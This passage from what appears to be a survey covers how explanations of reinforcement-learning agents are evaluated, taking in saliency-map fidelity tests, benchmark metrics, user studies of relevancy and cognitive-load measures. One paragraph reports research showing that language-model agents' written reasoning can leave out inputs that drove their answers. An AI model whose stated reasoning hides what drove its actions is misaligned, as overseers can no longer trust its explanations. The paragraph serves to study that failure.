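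The score did affect the agent, so the map correctly marked it, but it would be a mistake to infer what the agent has learned from bright pixels alone. Atrey and colleagues used only two games and one training algorithm, and they chose claims that were popular or looked interesting, so their results don't show how many of the 46 published claims are wrong. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them with experiments. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still use the maps mainly to explore, although some have begun to measure them systematically.

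These tests still needed a person to propose what a saliency map meant. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced that step with computation. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* compared five ways of making maps on four Atari games, using 1,000 states per game.

Their first check can expose a method that does not work at all, though it doesn't measure fidelity directly. The researchers replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a lot. Most maps did, but those from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method changed little when the output layer became random. That method adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change for the chosen action, the problem largely disappeared.

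The second check, an insertion test, starts with the screen fully covered and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, beginning with those that are most relevant on the map. If the map is right, the network's output for its original action should rise quickly, so the score is the area under the curve of that output. Huber and colleagues avoided the opposite test, which covers the most relevant pixels first, because it is too similar to how these methods make their maps.

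The results depended heavily on what covered the pixels. One of the five methods, occlusion, slides a patch of a single colour across the screen and records how the output changes. These are its average scores in Pac-Man when the output is the Q-value:

| Map | Screen covered in black | Screen covered in random noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
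| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The versions of occlusion differ only in the colour of the patch, but each does far better than a random map on one test and worse than random on the other.

The choice of output also mattered. A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is, so Huber and colleagues also used the advantage, which isolates the action by subtracting the average Q-value over all actions. In Pac-Man, the displayed score is a good sign of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to pick a move. SARFA, a method that concentrates on the chosen action, never highlighted the score in the maps they looked at, while the other methods regularly did. When black covered the screen, SARFA did best on the advantage in three of the four games. With random noise, all five methods were no better than random maps in Frostbite and Space Invaders, where the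 random maps scored higher by tiny margins.

These scores may even be inflated, because the researchers chose the settings from 4,918 combinations using the same insertion test. In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) concludes that no method shows in general which part of the screen mattered most, and that each answers a narrower question. For example, SARFA with black patches shows which objects had to be present for the agent to choose its action in Pac-Man, where black is the background. Even a faithful map may not help a reader. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) found that adding saliency maps to policy summaries did not significantly improve people's performance in most cases.

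### XRL-Bench and later benchmarks

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, set out to compare methods on standard tasks with standard measures. Four of their six environments describe the state as a list of numbers: Cart Pole (4 features), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game (520). The other two, Breakout and Pong, use images. The benchmark has four measures of fidelity and one of stability:

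| Measure | What the researcher does | Better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIM | Sets the important features to zero and counts how often the action stays the same | Low |
| AUM | Does the same to the unimportant features | High |
| PGI | Adds slight noise to the important features and measures the change in the policy's output | High |
| PGU | Does the same to the unimportant features | Low |
| RIS | Changes the state slightly and divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the state | Low |

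For the first four metrics, the researchers repeat the test with different numbers of features and summarize the results as the area under a curve. RIS uses the largest ratio among nearby states. It does not measure fidelity, since an explanation that is the same for every state would have a perfect RIS of 0.

On the four environments without images, TabularSHAP had the best result in seven of the eight comparisons on AIM and AUM. Xiong and colleagues introduced this method themselves. It trains a set of decision trees to imitate the policy and then calculates how much each feature contributes to the trees' output. On PGI and PGU, however, TabularLIME won four of the eight comparisons. TabularLIME fits a simple model around each individual state. Some of the results for Lunar Lander show how much the two pairs of measures disagree:

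| Method | AIM (low is better) | AUM (high is better) | PGI (high is better) | PGU (low is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |

The ranking is exactly reversed. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results on PGI and PGU to the uncertainty that noise introduces. That may be right, but setting features to zero is as arbitrary as adding noise, and the benchmark gives no independent reason to prefer it.

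Every method except TabularSHAP had more trouble with Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. For these methods, the action stayed the same more often after the researchers removed the important features than after they removed the unimportant ones, the opposite of what should happen if the explanations are faithful. All five methods tested on images did poorly on Pong. Removing the unimportant pixels left the action unchanged only about 15% to 17% of the time, roughly what a random choice among six actions would give.

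Methods that use the network's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes in each input) did best on images overall. One of them, DeepSHAP, was also the most stable method in three of the six environments. For methods that give some features negative importance, the researchers ranked features both with and without the minus sign and kept the better result. This affects how the methods rank, because those that produce only positive values could not benefit.

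Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of score in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. Their newer benchmark, EvalXRL, gives a language model a deliberately broken agent and an explanation method, and asks it to repair the agent. One planned fault is a temperature sensor in a data centre that reads 5°C too high. The score compares the repaired agent's performance with that of agents repaired without any explanation method. This avoids the choice between zeros and noise, but it measures usefulness to a programmer, not fidelity. Rachum and colleagues have so far published the design and their hypotheses, and a pilot run is to follow.

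### What to put in place of an input

Much of this disagreement arises because a network needs a value for every input. A researcher who removes a feature has to put another value in its place, and that value carries information of its own. In Cart Pole, for example, setting every feature to zero describes a motionless pole standing upright in the middle of the track, which is the best situation the agent can be in.

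Other replacements produce states that never occur when the policy runs. For example, a Pac-Man screen is never half full of random noise. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's output may not be well defined for altered images. If the action changes, the replaced input may have mattered, or the network may have responded erratically because the image was so unusual.

Researchers who study image classifiers have the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes how Hooker and colleagues tried to solve it by retraining the model without the important features. Several methods were little better than random rankings. Retraining is less helpful for explaining a particular policy, because it produces a new policy that may rely on different inputs.

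Another option is to fill the gap using only states that the policy visits. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) does this by averaging the policy's behaviour over all visited states that match the known features, weighted by how often each is visited. Suppose a researcher hides the load when the battery is low and the path is clear. The robot must then be in state 7 or state 8. If it visits state 7 three times as often, the average policy moves with probability 0.75 and recharges with probability 0.25.

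This fails when features are correlated. The robot in the previous section had a lamp that lit up whenever it carried a load. If the researcher hides the load but not the lamp, every visited state with the lamp on also has a load, so the average restores the load and the action stays the same. Hiding only the lamp has no effect either, for the same reason. Both features look irrelevant, although the network must use at least one of them. Researchers could find out which only by testing an unrealistic state, where the lamp is on without a load or off with one. They therefore have to choose between realistic inputs and unrealistic ones that can separate correlated features but give results that are harder to trust.

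Features can also mask each other's effects even when they are uncorrelated. In state 6, the battery is low, there is an obstacle and there is no load, so the robot recharges. Removing the obstacle or adding a load doesn't change the action on its own, but doing both makes the robot move. A test that changes one feature at a time would therefore score both the obstacle and the load as irrelevant.

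Trying every combination solves this for a small number of features. *STACHE* (2025) searches exactly through states made up of separate features and queries the policy itself, so it needs no surrogate. Part of its explanation is the region of states reachable by small changes that don't alter the action. For the robot in state 7, that region consists of states 3, 4 and 7 when features are changed one at a time. An exhaustive search would be infeasible for the 520 features of Dunk City Dynasty. Even a complete search may include states that never occur.

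### Written reasoning in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a reader can treat that text as the explanation. Turpin and colleagues showed that such reasoning can leave out a feature that demonstrably drove the answer, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reuses their method. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) proposes a test for systems that match patients to clinical trials. If the system names a condition as decisive, changing that condition should reverse the decision. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests agents by swapping the reasoning instead of the input. The agents had to decide whether to move a log file, and each pair of histories differed in whether the file was locked. With its own reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs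 and never moved a locked one. Given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. A second small model, Qwen3.5-9B, moved the unlocked file in 41 of 104 pairs with its own reasoning, and the locked file in 41 after the swap. The action therefore depended strongly on the written reasoning, even when the reasoning contradicted the history. But the experiment does not test whether the reasoning includes every input that shaped it, so it does not rule out the omissions that Turpin and colleagues found.

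## Relevancy: whether an explanation answers the reader's question

An explanation can match a policy perfectly and still leave out what its reader wants to know. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, therefore judge interpretations of a model by three criteria:

- Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data.
- Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned.
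- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.

Performance is a policy's counterpart to predictive accuracy. Descriptive accuracy is close to fidelity but stricter than an agreement rate, because it concerns what the model has learned as well as its outputs.

Relevancy is defined for a particular audience and problem, so changing either can change whether an explanation is relevant. In genetics, for example, Murdoch and colleagues expect a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician to want different but mutually consistent interpretations of the same model. The problem also affects how much each kind of accuracy matters. Someone checking a model for unfairness needs descriptive accuracy above all, while someone who only wants ideas for a better model may care more about predictive accuracy.

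### One robot, two questions

Suppose the delivery robot is in state 7, with a low battery, a clear path and a load on board. An operator wants to know what it will do next. The ordered list agrees with the policy in all eight states, and the operator needs only its first line to see that the robot will move.

An engineer who reads the log afterward asks why the robot did not recharge. The list gives part of the answer, since it shows that the robot would have recharged without the load. But it doesn't show why a load outweighs a low battery, which the engineer needs to know before changing the reward. A reward decomposition would help more. Suppose the Q-values used earlier for state 7 split like this:

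| Action | Deliveries | Battery | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move | 13 | −3 | 10 |
| Recharge | 9 | −1 | 8 |

Moving gains 4 on deliveries and loses only 2 on the battery. This tells an engineer who thinks the robot takes too much risk which part of the reward to look at. Both explanations can be perfectly faithful, so a fidelity score can't show which one to give each reader.

An explanation with a known error may still be good enough for some readers. The short rules are wrong only in state 7, and an operator whose robot always charges before picking up a load might never see that state.

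### Turning a judgement into a measurement

Nobody can count insight directly. What a researcher can do is choose the readers, the question and a task that depends on the answer, then count how often the readers succeed. A simple score compares them with similar people who do the same task without the explanation:

gain = share of correct answers with the explanation − share of correct answers without it

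The second term matters because people can often guess the robot's actions without an explanation. A sensible person might well guess the short rules, which are right in seven of the eight states. The best explanation could then add only 12.5 percentage points to their accuracy, although a comparison with random guessing among three actions would suggest a gain of 67. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a "No Explanation" condition to account for this, and say the condition could include a plain description of the agent's next action.

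Murdoch and colleagues consider solving a real problem with an explanation to be stronger evidence of its relevancy than a user study. In one of their examples, researchers extracted combinations of features from a trained model and used them to identify interactions between fruit fly genes with 80% accuracy. Few people would dispute that an explanation is relevant when it produces such findings. User studies are less direct, and they often measure relevancy to general crowdworkers instead of the specialists who would use the explanation.

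Gyevnar and Towers collect measures for explanations used in debugging, where a person checks an agent before release or investigates a failure afterward, and in teaming, where people and agents work together.

| Use | What the researcher measures | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debugging | How often people predict the agent's next action or actions | Works in any environment with few actions | People may guess; says little about long-term behaviour |
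| Debugging | How often people pick the agent's goal from a list | Easy to score | Requires several agents trained on different rewards |
| Debugging | How often people predict the agent's next sub-goal | Informative in long tasks | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Debugging | How often people find a change to the state that changes the action | Easy to check | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
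| Teaming | The score of the team | Usually easy to measure | A team may do well without an explanation |
| Teaming | How much teammates get in each other's way | A practical problem | Hard to measure |

They also include response time for both uses.

The operator's question fits the first row. The fourth row comes closest to the engineer's question, because the researcher could ask which change to state 7 would have made the robot recharge. But the score covers only the researcher's question, so a reader of the ordered list could correctly answer "remove the load" or "add an obstacle" without knowing why the load outweighed the battery.

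Some tests also exclude the explanations that would help most, because those explanations reveal the answer. The first test excludes explanations that name the next action, and the fourth excludes most counterfactual explanations. This limitation, which Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge, is one reason to use more than one test.

They want to measure "actionability", the ability of an explanation to affect or change what people do. Taken literally, this definition is too broad because it includes misleading explanations, such as those Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students, which changed the students' decisions a great deal. Most of the debugging tests avoid this problem because they have right answers.

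### Why ratings are not enough

Many user studies instead ask people how satisfied or confident they are. Gyevnar and Towers object that such ratings measure opinions, not whether the explanation works for its purpose. Ratings may also depend more on the participants and the wording of each question, which makes the results harder to reproduce. Milani and colleagues similarly argue that it is not enough to know that people believe an explanation is useful.

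Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect ratings alongside objective measures. Ratings show which explanation people prefer, and so perhaps which one they would adopt. Researchers can also use them to check whether people are confident when they are right, since a reader who is confident and wrong may be worse off than one who has seen no explanation.

Two experiments in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) show how much the choice matters. In the first, which used only ratings, 26 student volunteers rated five kinds of explanation for agents that played Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Two were saliency maps and three were videos. One video showed what the agent had done after a similar moment in the past. Another showed an example of the "skill" the agent seemed to be using, meaning a repeated sequence of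 actions with a common purpose. The third showed the same kind of example with a written description.

On a scale from 1 to 5, both saliency maps averaged 2.5, while the videos averaged 3.5, 3.3 and 4.0. When students compared two explanations directly, they preferred the videos to the maps 83.3% of the time on average. The percentages for individual pairs are all multiples of one sixth, so each may be based on very few answers.

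The written descriptions made the skill videos the students' clear favourite, but the skills themselves were questionable. Towers compared skills that an algorithm had found in Breakout with skills labelled by hand. Examples of the same automatically found skill often shared no distinctive sequence of actions, and their lengths ranged from a single action to several hundred. The students may have liked seeing what might happen next, whether or not the grouping made sense. Towers concedes that the survey showed only that students preferred the explanations, not whether they were more effective.

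Students' familiarity with the game may also have affected their ratings. Most knew Breakout and Space Invaders but not Seaquest. They rated the two maps 0.2 and 0.25 points lower for Seaquest, while their ratings of the videos changed by between −0.15 and +0.25 points. Towers suspects that a map only makes sense to people who know the game, but with 26 students, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

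### Asking what the agent is trying to do

The second experiment is the goal-identification study that *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* also reports. Towers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as fast as possible. For each type of explanation, each of the 100 participants answered four questions, in which they saw a screen with an explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four options. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last three columns give average ratings from 1 to 5.

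| Explanation | Correct | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The statement of the next action got almost the same rating for understanding as the video, but its accuracy was 24 points lower. Participants probably understood a sentence such as "move left", but it didn't help them much to work out the goal.

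The chart of expected rewards had the lowest ratings and the second-highest accuracy. Much of that accuracy came from one goal, losing a life. The agent with that goal was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the sign alone, and they identified it 50.5% of the time. They were close to chance on the other three goals.

Participants' confidence was also a poor predictor of their accuracy. Of the 48 answers they gave while feeling very confident after reading the next action, 20.8% were correct, compared with 60.3% of 58 such answers after the video. Across all participants, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.16. The paper cites two earlier studies of agents trained on different rewards, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, which also found poor performance alongside high confidence.

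The question favoured the two explanations that did best, both developed by Towers, because they concern the agent's future and the other two concern only its next action. If the question had been which part of the screen affected the current move, the saliency map might have done best. The video's 53.0% therefore measures its relevance to one question, for people recruited online. The 61 participants with no AI experience did slightly better overall than the 39 with some (36.2% against 33.0%).

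### Summaries for different kinds of reader

Two people with the same question may also use the same explanation differently. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied this with policy summaries. They considered two kinds of reader:

- An imitating reader predicts that the agent will do what it did in the most similar state in the summary.
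- A goal-inferring reader works out what the agent is rewarded for, then predicts the actions that would earn those rewards.

These readers need different examples. A goal-inferring reader who sees the delivery robot move in state 7 might conclude that it values finishing a delivery more than charging. An imitating reader might expect it to move in states 5 and 8 as well, since each differs from state 7 in only one feature. The robot recharges in both, so that reader would need to see those states too.

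Lage and colleagues formalise the choice of summary as follows. Let T be a set of k examples, M a model of the reader, and π̂(T, M) the policy that such a reader would reconstruct from T. The best summary is then

the T that maximises ρ(π̂(T, M), π), with |T| = k

where ρ measures how similar the reconstructed policy is to the real one. The same policy can have a different best summary for each M.

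They first tested this with simulated readers. In one task, an agent crossed a grid of coloured tiles with different rewards. In another, it chose drugs for a simulated HIV patient. For the summaries that they later showed to people, these are the shares of unseen states in which the simulated reader predicted the action correctly:

| Task | Reader | Summary for this reader | Summary for the other reader |
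| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV treatment | Imitating | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| HIV treatment | Goal-inferring | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Coloured grid | Imitating | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Coloured grid | Goal-inferring | 0.91 | 0.20 |

The loss from assuming the wrong reader ranges from 13 to 71 percentage points. In a third task, a small version of Pac-Man, a goal-inferring reader did about equally well with either summary, so a mismatch doesn't always make much difference.

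The researchers then recruited 147 people online. Each saw one summary for one task and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. In the HIV task, people scored 0.45 with the summary for imitating readers and 0.33 with the other; guessing would score 0.25. This fits the methods they reported, since 78% described comparing similar cases and only one person described inferring a goal. Simulated imitating readers had dropped from 0.67 to 0.33 on the same nine states, so people's scores fell about a third as much with the wrong summary.

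On the coloured grid, the summary made no real difference (0.38 and 0.37). Descriptions were more mixed there, with 27% of people inferring goals, 15% imitating and the rest too vague to classify. Those who described imitating scored 0.27. Those who described inferring goals scored 0.66, but they did equally well with either summary. Some people used clues that neither model included, such as a tile's position on the screen, although the instructions said the agent went only by colour. A model of the reader can clearly help, but only if it resembles what the reader does, which may vary from person to person.

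Milani and colleagues take the study as support for measuring relevancy. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) showed people video highlights of game-playing agents with different strengths and weaknesses. They reached a related conclusion, that which highlights helped depended on what people had to judge about the agent. Showing only good moments or only bad ones could give people wrong expectations, while a mix of common and rare situations helped them judge the agent's general ability.

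### Relevant inputs are something else

Researchers also call an input relevant when it affects the model's output, as in the name SARFA ("Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution"). Relevance in this sense is a fact about the policy, and researchers can test it without readers by altering inputs, as in the previous section.

In state 7, only the load and the obstacle are relevant inputs, but the engineer asked about the battery. A map of the relevant inputs would describe the policy correctly but would not answer that question.

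SARFA's results differ greatly between the two senses. It did well in several of the tests that Huber, Limmer and André ran on inputs, but Towers's participants did no better than chance with it. For each of the four goals, their most common answer was wrong. They mistook the agent whose goal was to lose a life for one whose goal was to eat dots 37 times, and identified it correctly 16 times. Towers suggests that the parts of the screen that matter for a goal differ between people and networks.

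In other cases the two senses coincide. Murdoch and colleagues describe a chart showing how much each feature contributed to a prediction that "Mr. Z" would be arrested. Race had the largest score. The chart identified the inputs relevant to the prediction, and that information was also relevant to someone checking the model for discrimination.

### Can relevancy scores be compared?

If relevancy depends on the reader, the question and the task, an explanation seems to have no single relevancy score, and scores from different studies would not be comparable. For example, in the experiments above, the video of past behaviour scored 53% in Ms. Pac-Man and the better HIV summary scored 45%, both against a chance level of 25%. We can't conclude that the video is more relevant, because the Ms. Pac-Man group had to recognise a goal and the HIV group had to predict drug treatments. Gyevnar and Towers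 accept that objective measures alone don't solve this problem, and that the lack of standard benchmarks prevents comparisons between studies.

The usual response is to give every explanation the same task. Milani and colleagues propose two kinds of benchmark: one compares explanations of a single type, such as decision trees, in the same environments, and the other compares explanations of any type that serve the same purpose. In Towers's second experiment, which works much like the latter, the video was better than the saliency map for recognising goals in Ms. Pac-Man.

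A shared task can rank explanations for that task, but it can't supply a general relevancy score, though researchers might treat a popular benchmark's ranking as one. The comparison also requires a shared audience. EvalXRL, a benchmark in which a language model uses explanations to repair a broken agent, keeps both the task and the reader the same, so its scores should be comparable with one another. Only a study with engineers could show whether those scores also predict which explanation helps a human engineer.

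## Cognitive load: how the reader's mental effort is measured

An explanation can answer the right question and still take more mental effort than its reader can spare. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* defines cognitive load as the total working memory resources that a learning task requires. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, and its capacity is small. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* cites Miller's estimate of about seven units of information and Cowan's of about four.

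### Two sources of effort

The size of a unit depends on what the reader already knows, so the same explanation can impose different loads on two people. Long-term memory stores knowledge in patterns called schemas, and working memory can handle a whole schema as one unit. Someone new to the delivery robot has to keep "the path is clear" and "there is a load on board" in mind as two facts. An operator who has watched the robot for a month may combine them as "out on a delivery", which takes up one unit.

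Cognitive load theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the material itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how it is presented. Intrinsic load grows with the number of logically related elements that a person must consider together. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* also lists germane load, the working memory that a person devotes to the intrinsic part, but Kalyuga has argued that this is essentially the same as intrinsic load. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (2026) applies the theory to software. The buttons for bold and italic text have a low intrinsic load because people can learn them one at a time, while 3D modelling has a higher one because many of its steps depend on one another.

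The robot example has both kinds of cognitive load. When the battery is low, the action depends on both the obstacle and the robot's load, so a reader has to consider three features at once. This cognitive load is intrinsic, and no accurate explanation can avoid it. The last line of the ordered list, "Otherwise, move", adds extraneous cognitive load for readers who want to know when it applies, because they have to work out which states the three lines above it don't cover. The only such state has a high battery, a clear path and no load, and a rule listing those conditions would make this step unnecessary. A reader who only wants the action in one given state doesn't have this problem.

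Better layout or wording can reduce extraneous load without lowering fidelity, but reducing intrinsic load requires training the reader or leaving out part of the policy, as the short rules do with state 7. Most instruments measure only total load, so researchers can't tell which kind they have reduced.

### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The best-known instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, published it in 1988 after 16 experiments in which people rated ten factors that might contribute to workload. They kept six scales, which people rate from 0 to 100. People also look at all 15 pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributes more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight. If rᵢ is the rating on scale i and wᵢ its weight, then

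weighted score = Σ wᵢrᵢ / 15

unweighted score = Σ rᵢ / 6

Suppose that somebody has to use the ordered list under time pressure and answers like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 2 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score is 63 and the unweighted score is 45. Much of the gap comes from physical demand, which is irrelevant to reading a list but counts for a sixth of the unweighted score.

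Gaps of this size occur in practice. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, used the questionnaire to evaluate itself. Seven people read a chart and completed the full version, and their ratings averaged 65 with weights and 52 without. A score of 52 in one paper and 65 in another could therefore describe the same experience. The full version took a median of 156 seconds and the short one 81, and people found the full version more frustrating. Only 20 people finished the study, so the timings are rough.

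Researchers disagree about whether the weights are worth the time. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) looked at 29 studies that compared the weighted and unweighted versions. The unweighted version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) consider the weights obsolete. They point out that a scale can never count for more than a third of the total, and that anyone who answers consistently must give one scale a weight of zero. Among 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, they found 14 that explicitly used the unweighted version and two the weighted one. In most of the others, the version was unclear. Twenty papers compared individual scales instead of overall scores.

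The score may not even respond to difficulty. Babaei and colleagues had 98 people type sentences with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People with the hard version needed 11.8 steps per character instead of 5.6, so the shorter time did make typing harder. But their average score was 48, compared with 52 for the easy version, a difference that could be due to chance.

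Each person in that experiment typed at only one speed, which may be part of the reason. Hart notes that people tend to adjust their use of a scale to the range of experiences they have in a study, so someone who has never tried the easy version may not rate the hard one as especially hard. Showing each reader only one explanation could cause the same problem. Hart also warns that doing a very different task immediately beforehand can affect the ratings, and that boredom can make an undemanding monitoring task score high. The boredom effect will probably happen to some extent when participants watch an agent for an hour.

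Babaei and colleagues advise against treating NASA-TLX scores as cognitive load. The questionnaire measures mental workload, a concept from aviation, while cognitive load theory comes from education, and nobody has established how much the two overlap. They recommend scales that psychologists have validated for cognitive load, such as Paas's single rating of mental effort or a questionnaire by Klepsch and colleagues that asks about each source of load separately.

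Studies of explanations measure cognitive load with various instruments. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 20 papers that measured it, of which five used NASA-TLX. *NeuroViz* (2026), which presents a tool for watching a neural network train, averaged only four of the six NASA-TLX scales. Its workload score was the lowest of the seven tools compared, but the paper reports that no difference between pairs of tools was significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper seems to have applied the correction twice. With a single correction, at least three of the six differences are significant.

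### Timing and testing readers

Other instruments record what people do instead of how they feel. Response time is the easiest measure to collect. A quick answer can mean that the explanation is easy to use, but it can also mean that the reader guessed or trusted the explanation without checking it. Researchers often time only the correct answers to reduce the effect of guessing, but this leaves out the people who found the explanation too hard to use.

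Accuracy may not reveal cognitive load because people try harder when a task gets more difficult. Two explanations may both lead to 90% correct answers even though one leaves its readers exhausted. Accuracy falls only when extra effort can no longer compensate for the difficulty, or when people stop making that effort.

In a recall test, people reproduce an explanation from memory. Researchers usually assume that a less demanding explanation leaves more capacity for remembering. But *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that people who recalled more of a simple or complex conversation with a chatbot also reported slightly more mental demand. The paper takes this as support for its workload ratings. The correlation was only 0.13, so the evidence is weak, but people may remember more because they worked harder. Recall may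 also be irrelevant for an operator who always has the explanation on the screen.

In a second-task test, the reader uses the explanation while doing something else, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If the key presses slow down, the explanation is presumably taking up mental capacity that the second task needs. According to multiple resource theory, which Babaei and colleagues summarise, two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resource. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading competes with watching the road. A tone task might therefore miss much of the effort of reading a decision tree, and a second task on the screen would probably detect more of it. People may also cope with an added task differently from a harder one, so the test can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

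Sensors that track eye movements, skin responses or brain activity avoid some of these problems, but they need equipment that an online study doesn't have.

### What slows people down in a set of rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran a careful experiment on the kind of explanation the delivery robot has. Their explanations were sets of rules, with each line giving some conditions and the resulting recommendation. They wrote the rules by hand so they could change one property at a time.

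To keep out prior knowledge, they invented two settings. In one, a machine learning system had worked out what food aliens like in different situations. In the other, it had worked out which medicines suit the aliens' symptoms. Every question concerned a new alien. Participants saw three facts about the alien and a rule set, and did one of three tasks:

- In simulation, they worked out a recommendation that would follow from the rules.
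- In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules.
- In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact would change the answer.

The researchers varied three properties of the rules, each in a separate experiment for each setting:

- For length, they used 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each recommendation.
- For new concepts, they used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions that came up more than once. Some rule sets defined each combination on a line of its own, gave it a name and then used the name. Others wrote the combination out in full wherever it was needed.
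- For repetition, the same condition appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

Each of the six experiments had 150 participants recruited online, 900 in total, but the analysis used the answers of only 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. Many were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too difficult, so the results describe people who could already use such rules reasonably well.

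These are the estimated effects on response time for correct answers, in seconds:

| Change to the rule set | Medicine | Food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Each new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Concepts and naming had significant effects in both settings, while repetition had no significant effect in either. According to the paper's text, line and term counts had significant effects only in the food setting, but the p-values in its table show significant effects only in the medicine setting.

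Naming concepts slowed readers down, though the researchers had expected it to save time. One reason is that each name needs a line to define it. The rule sets had three concepts on average, so naming them added three lines. At about a second per line, that explains only part of the 8 to 13 second delay. Lage and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from having to look for the answer in two places, first the definition and then the rule that uses it. The design also gave names little chance to save time, because each name appeared only twice, readers had never seen it before, and they needed every concept to answer the question.

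The first line of the robot's ordered list could read "On a delivery run, move", with "delivery run" defined elsewhere as a clear path and a load on board. This experiment suggests that a newcomer would be faster with the original line. An operator who uses the term every day may already remember it as a single unit, but the experiment can't show this because it deliberately excluded familiar terms.

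None of the variations had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so the harder rule sets made people slower instead of less accurate. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower. Participants' ratings of difficulty mostly followed response time, though that may partly be because people who work for a fixed fee dislike slow tasks.

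The type of question mattered as much as the rules. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and people got more of them wrong. An engineer who asks what would have made the robot recharge is asking a counterfactual question, so they may face a heavier load than an operator who uses the same rules to predict the next action.

### Putting a number on a chart

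If researchers knew how much effort each part of an explanation takes, they could estimate its load without recruiting readers every time. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, attempted this for charts explaining models that predict a number, such as a house price, by adding up a contribution from each feature. In a generalised additive model, each contribution is a curve, shown in its own small graph, while in a linear model each feature has a single multiplier, which a bar can show. COGAM, short for Cognitive-GAM, mixes the two. It smooths some of the curves, straightens others and drops the least useful features.

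The method counts "visual chunks", pieces that a viewer takes in as a unit. Earlier experiments by Carswell and colleagues had found that people take longer to understand a line graph when its trend changes more often, especially when it reverses. The count works as follows:

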